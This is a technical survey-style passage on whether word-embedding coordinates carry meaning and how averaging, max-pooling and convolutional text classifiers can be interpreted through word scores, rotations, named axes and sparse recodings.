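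Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, set out this argument for GloVe, word2vec and an older method, latent semantic analysis, which factorises a table of counts directly. With 300 coordinates, one can choose the 90,000 entries of $A$ almost freely. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves a related result for a similar family of models. If one picks as many words as there are coordinates, and their vectors are linearly independent, one can replace those vectors with any other linearly independent ones and then adjust the remaining vectors so that the model fits the text exactly as well as before. For example, one could make the vector for "dentist" a 1 followed by 299 zeros.

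Some choices of $A$ affect other uses of the vectors. Nearest-neighbour lists and analogy tests rely on the cosine between two vectors, and Carrington and colleagues show that only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve all cosines. If $A$ stretches some directions more than others, the new table fits the corpus equally well but may score differently on word tests. These scores are often improved by rescaling the columns of a factorised table by a power of their singular values, which measure each column's share in the fit. According to Carrington and colleagues, this rescaling only replaces one optimal solution with another.

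For the vectors that people download, the argument covers only rotations and reflections, because these vectors are the sums $w_i + \tilde{w}_i$. For a rotation or reflection, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, so both parts and their sum change in the same way. A stretch changes the two parts differently, so the new sum is no longer a simple transformation of the old one. Rotations and reflections still leave 44,850 free parameters, enough to scramble every column.

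Carrington and colleagues list conventions that remove the ambiguity by leaving only one solution. The columns of the word table must have length one and be at right angles to each other, the columns of the context table must also be at right angles to each other and sorted by size, and a rule fixes the signs. These conventions make the columns reproducible, but a reproducible column need not correspond to any concept that people have a word for.

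### Why the classifier's weights do not settle it

One might hope that the labelled data give the coordinates a meaning that the corpus did not. With averaged vectors $\bar{x}$, output weights $u$ and a constant $b$, the logit is $u\cdot\bar{x} + b$. If the table changes by $A$, weights changed by $A^{-\top}$ give the same logit for every text:

$$(A^{-\top}u)\cdot(A\bar{x}) = u\cdot\bar{x}$$

If the weights are $(3, 1)$, the word $(0.5, -1.0)$ scores $1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$. After the rotation used above, the weights are $(1, 3)$ and the word is $(1.1, -0.2)$, which gives $1.1 - 0.6 = 0.5$. The two classifiers agree on every text, but the large weight has moved from the first coordinate to the second. With 300 coordinates, one could rotate the table so that all or none of the weight fell on coordinate 137. A large weight on that coordinate is therefore no evidence that the classifier relies on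 some property stored there.

*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about embeddings and prediction layers in general. It recommends interpreting a model's predictive performance and the relations between its vectors, not the coordinate values.

Some classifiers do depend on the axes. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights does not, because a rotation preserves the length of $u$, so training on the rotated table returns the rotated weights. But a penalty on the absolute values of the weights drives many of them to exactly zero, and which ones depends on how the table is rotated. A rotated copy of the same vectors would produce a different short list of active coordinates, even though each list looks easy to interpret. Decision trees have the same problem because they split on one coordinate at a time. Max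 pooling also treats each coordinate separately, because it selects the largest value in every column.

### Training may still favour some axes

The rotation argument is about the training objective, but a downloaded table of word vectors comes from one training run. That run's starting values or optimiser could have favoured some axes over others.

Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad. This optimiser keeps a running total of squared gradients for each number in the table and divides each step by the square root of that total, so numbers with a history of large gradients move less. With plain gradient descent, which keeps no such totals, starting from a rotated copy of the table makes every later state a rotated copy too. This does not hold for AdaGrad, because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first.

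Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied this effect in models that, like GloVe, depend on two tables only through their product. The models had to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of simple structure from too few measurements, so infinitely many answers fitted the data. Singh tested nine optimisers. The four that treat rotated starting points alike, including gradient descent, each reached a relative error below 0.3 at some step size. None of the five that rescale coordinates separately did, and Adam, the best known of them, stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for a rotation inside their attention layers. After training with Adam, the corresponding weight products differed by 56%.

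AdaGrad uses the same kind of coordinate-wise squares, though it was not among the nine. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) name it alongside Adam as an adaptive method and show that even a small rotation of the data can lead Adam to a worse decision boundary than gradient descent finds.

The objection is therefore right that the axes of a trained GloVe table are probably not interchangeable with those of a rotated copy. But AdaGrad responds only to the sizes of gradients, so the choice of axes can affect training without any axis meaning anything to people. The column numbers are also arbitrary. Singh notes that Adam behaves identically if one reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, and the same holds for AdaGrad, so whatever column 137 contains after one run could turn up in column 12, with the opposite sign,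 after another. Each run may still produce some columns that line up with recognisable concepts, but only measurement can establish whether it does.

### What people and word lists find in the columns

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) compared GloVe's coordinates with 110 categories of words, such as metals, cooking and cars. The categories contain 6,559 different words, taken mostly from lists made for teaching. The vectors were trained on English Wikipedia, and the test used the 50,000 most frequent words.

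To score a coordinate, they ranked all the words by their value on it. For a category of 91 words, they took the 455 highest and the 455 lowest words and calculated the share of the category that appeared in each group. The coordinate's score is the largest share it reached for any category in either group. Averaged over all 300 coordinates, GloVe scored 12.0 out of 100 and a table of random numbers scored 5.1. The random table scores above zero because each coordinate has 220 chances to match a category by luck.

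A few coordinates were fairly easy to interpret. The second mostly picked out the sciences, but the 45th combined housing, rooms and sciences, and the sixth responded weakly to many categories. Words for mathematics stood out on only a few coordinates, while words for animals and tools were spread over many.

The gap between 12.0 and 5.1 does not show that GloVe's axes are better than other directions in the same space. Words of the same category lie close together in GloVe but are scattered in the random table, so any direction through the GloVe space would have some of those clusters at its ends. The right control is a randomly rotated copy of GloVe, which Şenel and colleagues did not score. They did train a second table from different starting values, and they report nearly identical category patterns apart from the order of the coordinates. However, they mean that the number of peaks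 and the total strengths were similar, which does not show that the same coordinates recur.

Their check of how the values are distributed also gives little support to the idea that the coordinate axes are special. On 255 of the 300 coordinates, they could not distinguish the values from a normal distribution. The other 45 deviated from it, mostly by small amounts. One would expect a roughly normal distribution along an arbitrary line through a cloud of points in many dimensions, because each value on such a line is a sum of many small contributions.

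Word intrusion is a test with human participants, originally developed for topic models. Participants see five words, four with high values on a coordinate and one with a low value, and have to find the odd one out. If the coordinate stands for something recognisable, this should be easy. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Vectors | Who judged | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | five people, 300 questions each | 28% |
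| fastText | online workers, three per question | 31% |

*Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) reports the GloVe result, in which the five participants found between 78 and 97 intruders each. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) reports the result for fastText, which also learns vectors from neighbouring words. The 95% interval for the fastText result runs from 27% to 34%, so the coordinates are slightly better than chance, though again a rotated copy might have done just as well. Either way, people could not see what the words in most columns had in common, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read a classifier through its coordinates.

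### How directions can carry meaning

A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, and a single coordinate is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. One can define a direction by means of words instead, for example as $v = w_{fabulous} - w_{dull}$, and rank other words by their dot product with $v$. If the whole table rotates, $v$ rotates with it, and the ranking stays as it was:

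$$(Av)\cdot(Aw) = v\cdot w$$

So if "unfulfilling" lies towards the "dull" end of this line, it does so in every rotated copy of the table, whereas a high value on coordinate 137 is specific to one copy.

Stretching the vectors can change such a ranking. Ranking words by a classifier's weight vector $u$ is more robust. If every word vector $w$ in the table is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, $u$ is multiplied by $A^{-\top}$, and the scores $u\cdot w$ stay the same. This is why Ostrowicki and Plisiecki could describe their hate-speech regression by the words at the two ends of its direction, even though they had compressed each vector to 62 numbers before fitting it.

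Şenel and colleagues also tested whether the categories have directions. They used 60% of each category's words to calculate a weight for every coordinate, based on how differently those words and the rest of the vocabulary were distributed along it. Then they checked whether the remaining 40% ranked high along the direction these weights define. They identified the held-out words better with these weights than with the category's average vector, even when they kept only the 25 largest weights per category. The information about each category is therefore spread over dozens of coordinates.

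Using the 110 directions as new coordinates raised the interpretability score from 12.0 to 71.3. Part of this rise comes from using the same word lists to define the directions and to score them, so the held-out test is better evidence.

### Turning the table to better axes

If the information lies in directions, one can rotate the axes to line up with useful ones. Principal component analysis picks the direction in which the words vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The rotation loses no information as long as one keeps every column, but the resulting axes depend on which words one analyses. Xue and colleagues gave each part of speech its own vectors and then reduced the number of columns. Separate principal axes for verbs, nouns, adjectives and other classes preserved the similarities among verbs and among adjectives better than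 one shared set did, so any single set of axes is a compromise between kinds of words.

Independent component analysis first rescales the table so that the words vary equally in all directions, which leaves principal component analysis no basis for preferring one axis over another. It then rotates the axes to make the columns as statistically independent of each other as possible. In practice, this means making each column's distribution as unlike a bell curve as possible. A column in which most words are near zero and a few have very large values fits this criterion well, and a person can describe it by looking at those few words. GloVe's original columns, by contrast, are mostly bell-shaped. The rescaling changes the cosines between word vectors, but an unpenalised linear classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights.

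Şenel and colleagues cite a result by Zobnin for a measure of interpretability based on how tightly words cluster along each coordinate. Under this measure, rotation can move interpretability from one coordinate to another but cannot change the total. People also still have to name the coordinates after a rotation. The methods below name them using a thesaurus, a list of opposites or the vocabulary itself.

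### A thesaurus term in the GloVe loss

Şenel and colleagues (in the 2018 work) changed the training of GloVe itself. They extracted 300 groups of related words from *Roget's Thesaurus*, such as government, food and warfare, and assigned one group to each coordinate. They then added a penalty for every word whose value on its group's coordinate is low:

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\Big[\big(w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2 + k\Big(\sum_{l:\,i\in F_l} g(w_{i,l}) + \sum_{l:\,j\in F_l} g(\tilde{w}_{j,l})\Big)\Big]$$

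$F_l$ is the group assigned to coordinate $l$, and $w_{i,l}$ is the value of word $i$ on that coordinate. The function $g(x)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2x}$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $1/(4ex)$ when $x$ is above it. It falls from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to 0.09 at $x = 1$, so the push weakens once a word has a clearly positive value. The factor $k$ was 0.1. Because the new term depends on individual coordinates, rotating the table changes the loss, so the rotation argument no longer applies.

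The penalty acts directly on only about 33,000 of the 90 million numbers in the word table. It affects the rest of the vocabulary indirectly, through co-occurrence. For example, "mujahideen" and "army" are not among the words listed for warfare but still got high values on its coordinate. In the word-intrusion test, the share of intruders found rose from 28% to 71%.

On film-review sentences, the accuracy of a classifier using averaged vectors rose from 72.6% to 78.3%. But the original GloVe vectors scored 77.3% in a second comparison in the same work, so the real gain may be as small as one point. The method also requires retraining the vectors from the corpus, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep an existing table.

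A method that needs much less computation did almost as well for classification. Şenel and colleagues averaged the ordinary GloVe vectors of the words in each thesaurus group, then used every word's dot products with the 300 averages as its new coordinates. Sentiment accuracy was 77.3%, and one version of the automatic interpretability score was 65.0, compared with 65.2 for the retrained vectors. But the share of semantic analogies solved fell from 79% to 12%.

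### Axes between opposites

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, took the idea of named scales from psychology, where people rate a concept between poles such as "cold" and "hot". They collected 1,468 pairs of opposites and, for each pair, subtracted one word's vector from the other's to get a direction. POLAR needs only the pretrained vectors and a few seconds of computation.

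The new coordinates are less simple than positions along those directions. Stack the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix $D$. The new vector $e$ of a word with the old vector $w$ has to satisfy

$$D^{\top}e = w$$

The difference vectors, weighted by the 1,468 numbers in $e$, must therefore add up to the original vector. Because there are far more pairs than the 300 original coordinates, many sets of weights satisfy this condition, and POLAR uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. So the value of "Alaska" on the "cold–hot" axis depends on which other pairs are in the list. If a second pair about temperature were added, part of that value would move to the new pair's axis. When the number of pairs is close to 300, the calculation becomes unstable, and Mathew and colleagues left that range out of their plots.

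If the pairs span the original space, a linear classifier can do anything with the POLAR vectors that it could do with the original ones. The measured differences in accuracy were small. With GloVe, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.2% at separating articles on atheism from articles on Christianity, stayed at 95.1% at separating baseball from hockey, and rose from 80.8% to 81.8% on sentiment. In each case, Mathew and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier and reported one they selected, so a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence that either set of vectors is better.

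They also asked three people to choose the five most fitting axes for each of 100 words. For each word, the annotators saw ten axes, five with the largest POLAR values and five from the lower half of the ranking. The axis that most annotators chose was among POLAR's five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% expected by chance. All five choices matched for only 9% of the words. The annotators agreed with each other on only two or three axes per word, which explains part of the mismatch.

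### Building words out of other words

Sparse coding represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of vectors. The weights become the word's new coordinates, and most of them are zero. Earlier versions learned the dictionary from the data, so people had to work out afterwards what each entry stood for. Templeton filled the dictionary with the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, so each of these coordinates already has a name. Another eleven entries represent mainly grammatical properties, such as being a noun or being in the past tense.

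For a dense vector $v$ and a dictionary $B$, the method looks for the sparse vector $s$ that minimises

$$\lVert v - sB\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_k |s_k|$$

The first part measures the error in the weighted sum's reproduction of the word, and the second penalises every weight. A larger $\alpha$ gives shorter descriptions and larger errors. At $\alpha = 0.35$, words have on average 20 non-zero weights. In the description of "carbon", "nitrogen" has a weight of 0.79 and "fossil" has 0.30, followed by smaller weights for "wood", "global" and "atoms", along with the grammatical entries.

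Templeton then trained a logistic regression on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, using the sum of the sparse vectors for the words in each review. The weights with the largest effect were −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible", +150 for "fabulous", −140 for "dull" and −132 for "dreary". Unlike the weights in an ordinary word-count classifier, each of these applies to a component that many words share, so a review that never contains "dreadful" still has a value on the "dreadful" coordinate if its other words have "dreadful" in their descriptions.

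With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 127 non-zero weights per word, the classifier reached 87.5%, compared with 85.4% for the original fastText vectors. The recoding loses information, because accuracy fell to 85.1% when Templeton multiplied these sparse vectors back into dense ones, and to 83.0% with $\alpha = 0.35$. The sparse classifier probably does better because it has about ten times as many weights to fit and because the recoding is not linear, which lets the sparse classifier draw distinctions that a linear classifier on the dense vectors cannot.

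SPINE, a 2018 method, produces sparse vectors with an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The hidden layer here has 1,000 units, of which only a few may be active for any word, and their values become the word's new coordinates. As with a learned dictionary, people still have to name the coordinates. When Şenel and colleagues applied SPINE to their GloVe vectors, the average correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.55 to 0.21. This result may understate what the method can do, because they used a vocabulary of 288,000 words, whereas SPINE's developers had reported results for 15,000.

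The table shows how these methods affected sentiment classification and analogies. The data and original vectors differ between rows, so only the change within a row is informative.

| Method | Source of the names | Sentiment accuracy | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus term in the loss | *Roget's Thesaurus* | 72.6% or 77.3% → 78.3% | 71.0% → 71.2% |
| POLAR on GloVe | pairs of opposites | 80.8% → 81.8% | 75.1% → 72.7% |
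| Word Equations, $\alpha = 0.1$ | dictionary words | 85.4% → 87.5% | 88% → 50% |
| SPINE, as re-run on GloVe | people, afterwards | 72.6% → 74.1% | 71.0% → 12.6% |

None of the methods lowered sentiment accuracy, but two greatly lowered scores on the analogy test. A classifier learns new weights for the new coordinates, whereas the analogy test uses cosines and has no weights to relearn. A developer who only wants an interpretable classifier can therefore ignore much of the drop in analogy scores.

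### Named coordinates for whole texts

Recent work applies the same ideas to vectors for whole texts and uses a large language model to name the coordinates. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass a text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recode its internal state at each token with a sparse autoencoder that has 65,536 units. Each unit becomes a coordinate, and the text's value on it is the unit's highest value at any token. To name a coordinate, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not, and writes a description. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, define each coordinate by its name, a yes/no question written by a language model, such as whether a text concerns health. The most detailed version has 13,914 questions. To save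 computation, a regression on an ordinary, uninterpretable text embedding predicts how the language model would answer them. Oda and colleagues group detailed questions under more general ones so that people have fewer to read, but they inspected only a sample of the questions by hand.

### Whether a named axis means what its name says

The name of a coordinate is a hypothesis about which words or texts have high values on it, and it can be wrong even if the method works as intended. In Templeton's sentiment classifier, the 24th-largest weight was +74, on a coordinate named "shall", which makes no sense as a sign of a favourable review. The words with the highest values on this coordinate were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". It seems to represent formal, old-fashioned language, which is rare in angry comments on the internet. In a classifier that sorts questions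 by the kind of answer they expect, the largest weight for questions about people was −77, on a coordinate named "wonder". That coordinate turned out to represent words like "how" and "why", as opposed to "who".

Ambiguous words cause similar trouble in the thesaurus-based vectors. The coordinate for taste has "polish" at the top, followed by words such as "classical" and "culture", but also "przeworsk", "kraków" and "warsaw". The thesaurus lists "polish" in the sense of refinement, but in lowercased text it is spelled the same as the nationality. A classifier with a large weight on this coordinate might therefore be responding to words about refinement or to words about Poland.

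Word intrusion would not reliably catch such errors, because it tests whether the top words belong together, not whether they fit the name. "Henceforth" and "herein", for example, belong together whatever name they are given. Templeton came closer to testing the names by showing them to some participants as hints, which raised the share of intruders found from 80% to 84%. The names helped on average, but this is weak evidence that any particular name is right. A more direct check is to build the axis without some of the words that fit the name, then see whether those words end up at the right end, as Şenel and colleagues did with their categories.

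Templeton also warns that sparse coding can give very different sparse vectors to two words with similar dense vectors. For example, if the dictionary contains both "dreadful" and "horrible", the method may describe one unfavourable word mainly by "dreadful" and a near-synonym mainly by "horrible". The classifier's weight is then divided between these two coordinates in a partly arbitrary way, so it is safer to interpret them as a group.

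The sign of a value on an axis also needs checking. Mathew and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs influenced a single prediction, to explain two decisions of a classifier that separates Christian from atheist articles. "Criminal–pastor" was among the most important axes for both decisions. In their text, the article classified as Christian has a value of −0.15 on this axis, which places it nearer to "pastor". The figure gives that value to the atheist article and +0.36 to the Christian one, which would place the Christian article nearer to "criminal". The figure also reverses the values for "faithful–nihilistic", so its two headings are probably swapped. The axis names alone would not have revealed the mistake, because they seem equally apt for both articles.

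## Classifiers whose predictions split exactly into word contributions

Some classifiers can be interpreted even if the coordinates of their word vectors have no meaning that people can name, because they compute a number for each word. The clearest case is a classifier that averages word vectors and applies a linear layer, since it is equivalent to a list of words with scores.

### From vectors to a word list

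The logit of an averaging classifier is the dot product of the output weights $u$ with the average word vector, plus a constant $b$. Taking the dot product with each word first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

$$z = b + u\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i)\Big) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u\cdot e(w_i)$$

Here $e(w_i)$ is the vector of the $i$-th word. The number $u\cdot e(w)$ depends only on the word $w$, so one can calculate it once for each word in the vocabulary and then throw the vectors away.

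Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, $u = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The text "great boring film" then works out as follows:

| Word | Vector | Score | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 | 0.700 |
| boring | (−0.6, 0.5) | −1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7 | −0.567 |
| film | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 |

The logit is 0.133, and the probability of a positive review is 0.53. The vector for "film" is not zero, but it is at right angles to $u$, so the word scores zero. Each word's score is the same in every text, but its share shrinks as the text gets longer. In a review of a hundred words, "great" would add only 0.021 to the logit.

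Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved the general version in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*. Any averaging classifier with a linear layer and $m$ classes can be replaced by one that has $m$ numbers per word, no further layer, and the same class probabilities as the original for every document. They also showed that $m - 1$ numbers per word are enough, so a two-class classifier needs one number per word instead of 300.

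Their proof also shows that, with several classes, a word's scores need to be compared across classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of a word's class scores does not change the predicted probabilities. A word that scores 2 for "sport", "business" and "politics" therefore does not favor any of the three over the others.

Zolotov and Kung conclude that word vectors longer than the number of classes cannot improve accuracy, which is true if training can choose every vector freely. With frozen GloVe vectors, training can choose only $u$ and $b$. Each word's score must then be a linear function of its pretrained vector, so longer vectors allow more possible assignments of scores to words.

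This restriction is useful for words that never occur in the labelled data, because they still have a vector and so get a score. In *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) tested such scores by fitting a logistic regression to the GloVe vectors of 3,000 words from a list of positive and negative words. The regression correctly classified over 95% of 1,000 other words from the list.

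The same restriction can hurt, because words with similar vectors have to get similar scores. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) compared a linear model on GloVe vectors with one on counts of words and short phrases. GloVe did better on film-review sentences (78.7% against 75.0%) but much worse on tweets sorted into six emotions (73.1% against 89.0%). This may be because words for different emotions often occur in similar contexts, so GloVe would place them close together, whereas a model on word counts can score each one separately.

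### Does averaging hide which words matter?

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced the fastText classifier in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. It has the structure described above, with a table, an average and a linear layer, but it learns its vectors from the labelled texts, unlike the word vectors also called fastText. Wang, Hu and Ji (2020) say that fastText cannot show "which words are more important" because it averages the word vectors. In *iCapsNets*, they propose a more complex network as an interpretable alternative to fastText and other existing classifiers.

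The claim is therefore wrong. In the example, the weights show directly that "great" matters most, "boring" second and "film" not at all. The claim would be right about someone who had only the averaged vector, (0.133, 0.133), since countless texts share it, but anyone explaining a prediction also has the text.

The fastText accuracies that Wang and colleagues list come from a version that also has entries for bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. "Not good" then has its own vector and score, in addition to those of "not" and "good". The logit still splits exactly, but into contributions from words and pairs, so anyone who wants one number per word has to decide how to divide each pair's score. Joulin and colleagues also save memory by using a hash function to sort bigrams into 10 million bins. Unrelated pairs can land in the same bin and share a score.

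On seven datasets, the version of iCapsNets for long documents is 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than fastText with bigrams. That may be a reason to use it, but it does not make the model more interpretable. Its explanations come from weights that the network calculates separately for each text, and Wang and colleagues support them with examples of highlighted phrases rather than a test of faithfulness.

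### What averaging costs in accuracy

The most thorough comparison of pooling with more complex networks is by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*. They call their models SWEMs, for simple word-embedding-based models, and tested them on 17 datasets. The models start from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which training then adapts. These are the accuracies on two topic datasets and one of positive and negative business reviews:

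| Model | Yahoo! Answers (topics) | AG News (topics) | Yelp (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 70.8% | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| Convolutional network on words | 70.9% | 91.5% | 95.1% |
| Convolutional network with 29 layers | 73.4% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| SWEM, average | 73.1% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| SWEM, maximum | 72.7% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| SWEM, average and maximum | 73.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% |

The first three rows come from earlier papers with different tuning. An LSTM that Shen and colleagues trained themselves reached 72.8% on Yahoo! Answers and 95.1% on Yelp. Averaging is therefore at least as accurate as the LSTM on topics and about 1.5 points less accurate on sentiment. The loss is larger for single sentences. On the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, averaging reached 83.9%, compared with 88.1% for Kim's convolutional network.

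Most of these SWEMs have a non-linear layer between the pooled vector and the output, so their predictions do not split into fixed word scores. Removing that layer from the model that uses both the average and the maximum lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 73.53% to 73.18% on Yahoo! Answers and from 93.76% to 93.66% on Yelp.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether word order explains the gap on sentiment. They shuffled the words in every training text and retrained the LSTM, leaving the test texts unchanged. Its accuracy on Yahoo! Answers hardly changed, but on Yelp it fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, about the level of the averaging model. After training on shuffled text, the LSTM misclassified one review that it had previously classified correctly. The review calls the staff friendly and the selection nice, then says the food is "just okay, not great". Most of its sentiment words are favourable,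 and the verdict depends on which of them "not" and "just" modify.

A linear averaging model cannot learn negation, however much data it gets. Suppose it scores "good" as more favourable than "bad". The texts "not good" and "not bad" have the same length and share the word "not", so their logits differ only by half the difference between the scores of "good" and "bad". The model must therefore score "not good" as more favourable than "not bad".

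The remedy that keeps the split exact is to score phrases as well as words. fastText does this with bigrams, which raises its accuracy on Yelp from 93.8% to 95.7%. But a table of phrases soon becomes very sparse. In the financial news sentences that Singh and colleagues used, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once. They run each phrase separately through a transformer, sum the resulting vectors and fit a linear layer, which gives every phrase a fixed score even if it is not in the training data. A model trained this way on one- and two-word phrases gave three-word phrases scores that had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a count-based model trained directly on three-word phrases.

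On film-review sentences, this method reached 81.6%, compared with 78.7% for the GloVe model and 87.5% for a fine-tuned BERT that processes the whole sentence. The list of scores shows exactly how the phrases add up to a prediction, but not how the transformer computed the vector for "not very amusing".

### Why single coordinates matter in max pooling

Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate instead of the average. For "great boring film", the largest first coordinate is 0.9, from "great", and the largest second coordinate is 0.5, from "boring". With the same weights as before, the logit is $2\times 0.9 - 0.5 = 1.3$, which splits exactly into 1.8 for "great" and −0.5 for "boring".

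A word's contribution depends on the other words in the text. "Boring" on its own would have a logit of −1.7, but next to "great" its first coordinate, −0.6, has no effect. If one deletes "great", "film" supplies the first coordinate, and the logit falls to $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. The logit drops by 1.6, although "great" was credited with 1.8. The word contributions of a max-pooling classifier must therefore be computed separately for each text.

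Single coordinates matter here because, in each text, only the word with the largest value in a coordinate influences the prediction through it. Rotating the embedding table could change which word that is. Training can also give a coordinate a meaning, because for each text it adjusts only the largest value in that coordinate and leaves the other words' values there unchanged.

Shen and colleagues found coordinates of this kind in a max-pooling model trained on Yahoo! Answers. The five words with the largest values in one coordinate included "justices", "impeached" and "neocons". The top words in another included "nonmetal", "pka" and "quarks", although the dataset has no label for chemistry, only one for science and mathematics. Most values in the model's embedding table were close to zero, while GloVe's were much more spread out.

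These vectors started from random numbers, not from GloVe, so the result is not evidence about the coordinates of a pretrained table. It shows that max pooling and topic labels can together produce readable coordinates. It is unclear how often they do so, because Shen and colleagues present seven coordinates and named the topics themselves.

### Reading the filters of a convolutional network

A one-layer convolutional network also uses max pooling, but over short phrases. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) analysed such networks in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. They started from 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, fine-tuned them along with the network, and used filters spanning two, three or four words. They trained the networks on film, electronics and business reviews labelled positive or negative.

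A filter of width three has a separate group of 50 weights, which Jacovi and colleagues call a slot, for each word in its window. Each slot gives every word a score, so the filter amounts to three lists of word scores, one for each position. The filter's value for a phrase is the sum of its three slot scores. For example, one filter from the electronics model gives "still working perfect" a value of $1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42$.

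The network replaces each filter's highest value with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), then multiplies the result by an output weight. If the output weight of the filter above were 0.5, "still working perfect" would add 3.21 to the logit, of which 0.79 comes from "still", 0.61 from "working" and 1.81 from "perfect". Summing over all filters gives an exact breakdown of the logit into word contributions, apart from constants that belong to no word. As with any max pooling, the breakdown is valid only for that text.

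#### Phrases that win by default

Max pooling picks a phrase for every filter, even when the text contains nothing the filter responds to strongly. For a filter that detects complaints, it will still pick a phrase from a glowing review. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold below which a filter's value can be ignored.

They first read the class each filter supports directly from its output weights. Then they ran many texts through the network and recorded each filter's value and whether the network predicted that filter's class. They set each filter's threshold at the lowest value above which the prediction matches the filter's class at least 75% of the time. When they set all values below the thresholds to zero, they discarded about 44% of the pooled values on film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it was evidently unnecessary.

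Removing values below the threshold makes explanations much shorter. In a review of a product that "fits perfectly", for example, a filter for the negative class picks "looking and offers", and the threshold removes it. But the shorter explanation describes a slightly different classifier, because the original network adds the small values to its logits. Those values may still decide some individual predictions, even if removing them leaves accuracy over the whole dataset unchanged.

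#### Several families of phrases in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues found that labeling a filter by its highest-scoring phrases, a common practice, can miss part of what the filter detects. They grouped all the phrases above a filter's threshold by their pattern of slot scores, and one filter from the business reviews had two groups. In the larger group, with 83% of the phrases, most of the score came from the last word, as in "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful". The other 17% began with "go wrong", and those two words supplied nearly all of the score. The filter supports the positive class, and "go wrong" fits because reviewers mostly write that one "can't go wrong" with a place.

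The slot lists can mislead too. In the electronics model, "crt" has the second-highest score of any word in the first slot of the "still working perfect" filter. Jacovi and colleagues explain that such a word hardly ever occurs next to others that score well, so it rarely gets through pooling, and its score is essentially random. A word's exact score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything about it. On average, the best phrase in real text scores 30% lower than the best combination possible from the slot lists. Someone could exploit these scores by inserting odd word combinations that push a filter far beyond its usual range.

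#### How a filter handles "not"

Some slots mainly serve to rule phrases out. The following values come from a single filter:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

"Useful" scores 3.96 with or without "not" before it. But "not" lowers the phrase's total below the filter's threshold, and in a longer text another phrase will probably score higher. A second filter can respond to "not bad", which is how a convolutional network overcomes the limit on averaging. This works only when the words fit within one window, so a filter of width four can't cover both "not" and "useful" in "not what I would call useful".

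An explanation that shows only the winning phrases omits suppressed phrases. To find them, Jacovi and colleagues searched for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word from a high-scoring one.

### Hidden layers

A classifier can apply a non-linear function to each word separately and still give each word a fixed score, but not if it applies the function to several words at once. In some of their models, Shen and colleagues passed every GloVe vector through a small network before pooling. Each word still had one vector, so with averaging and a linear output it would still have one score.

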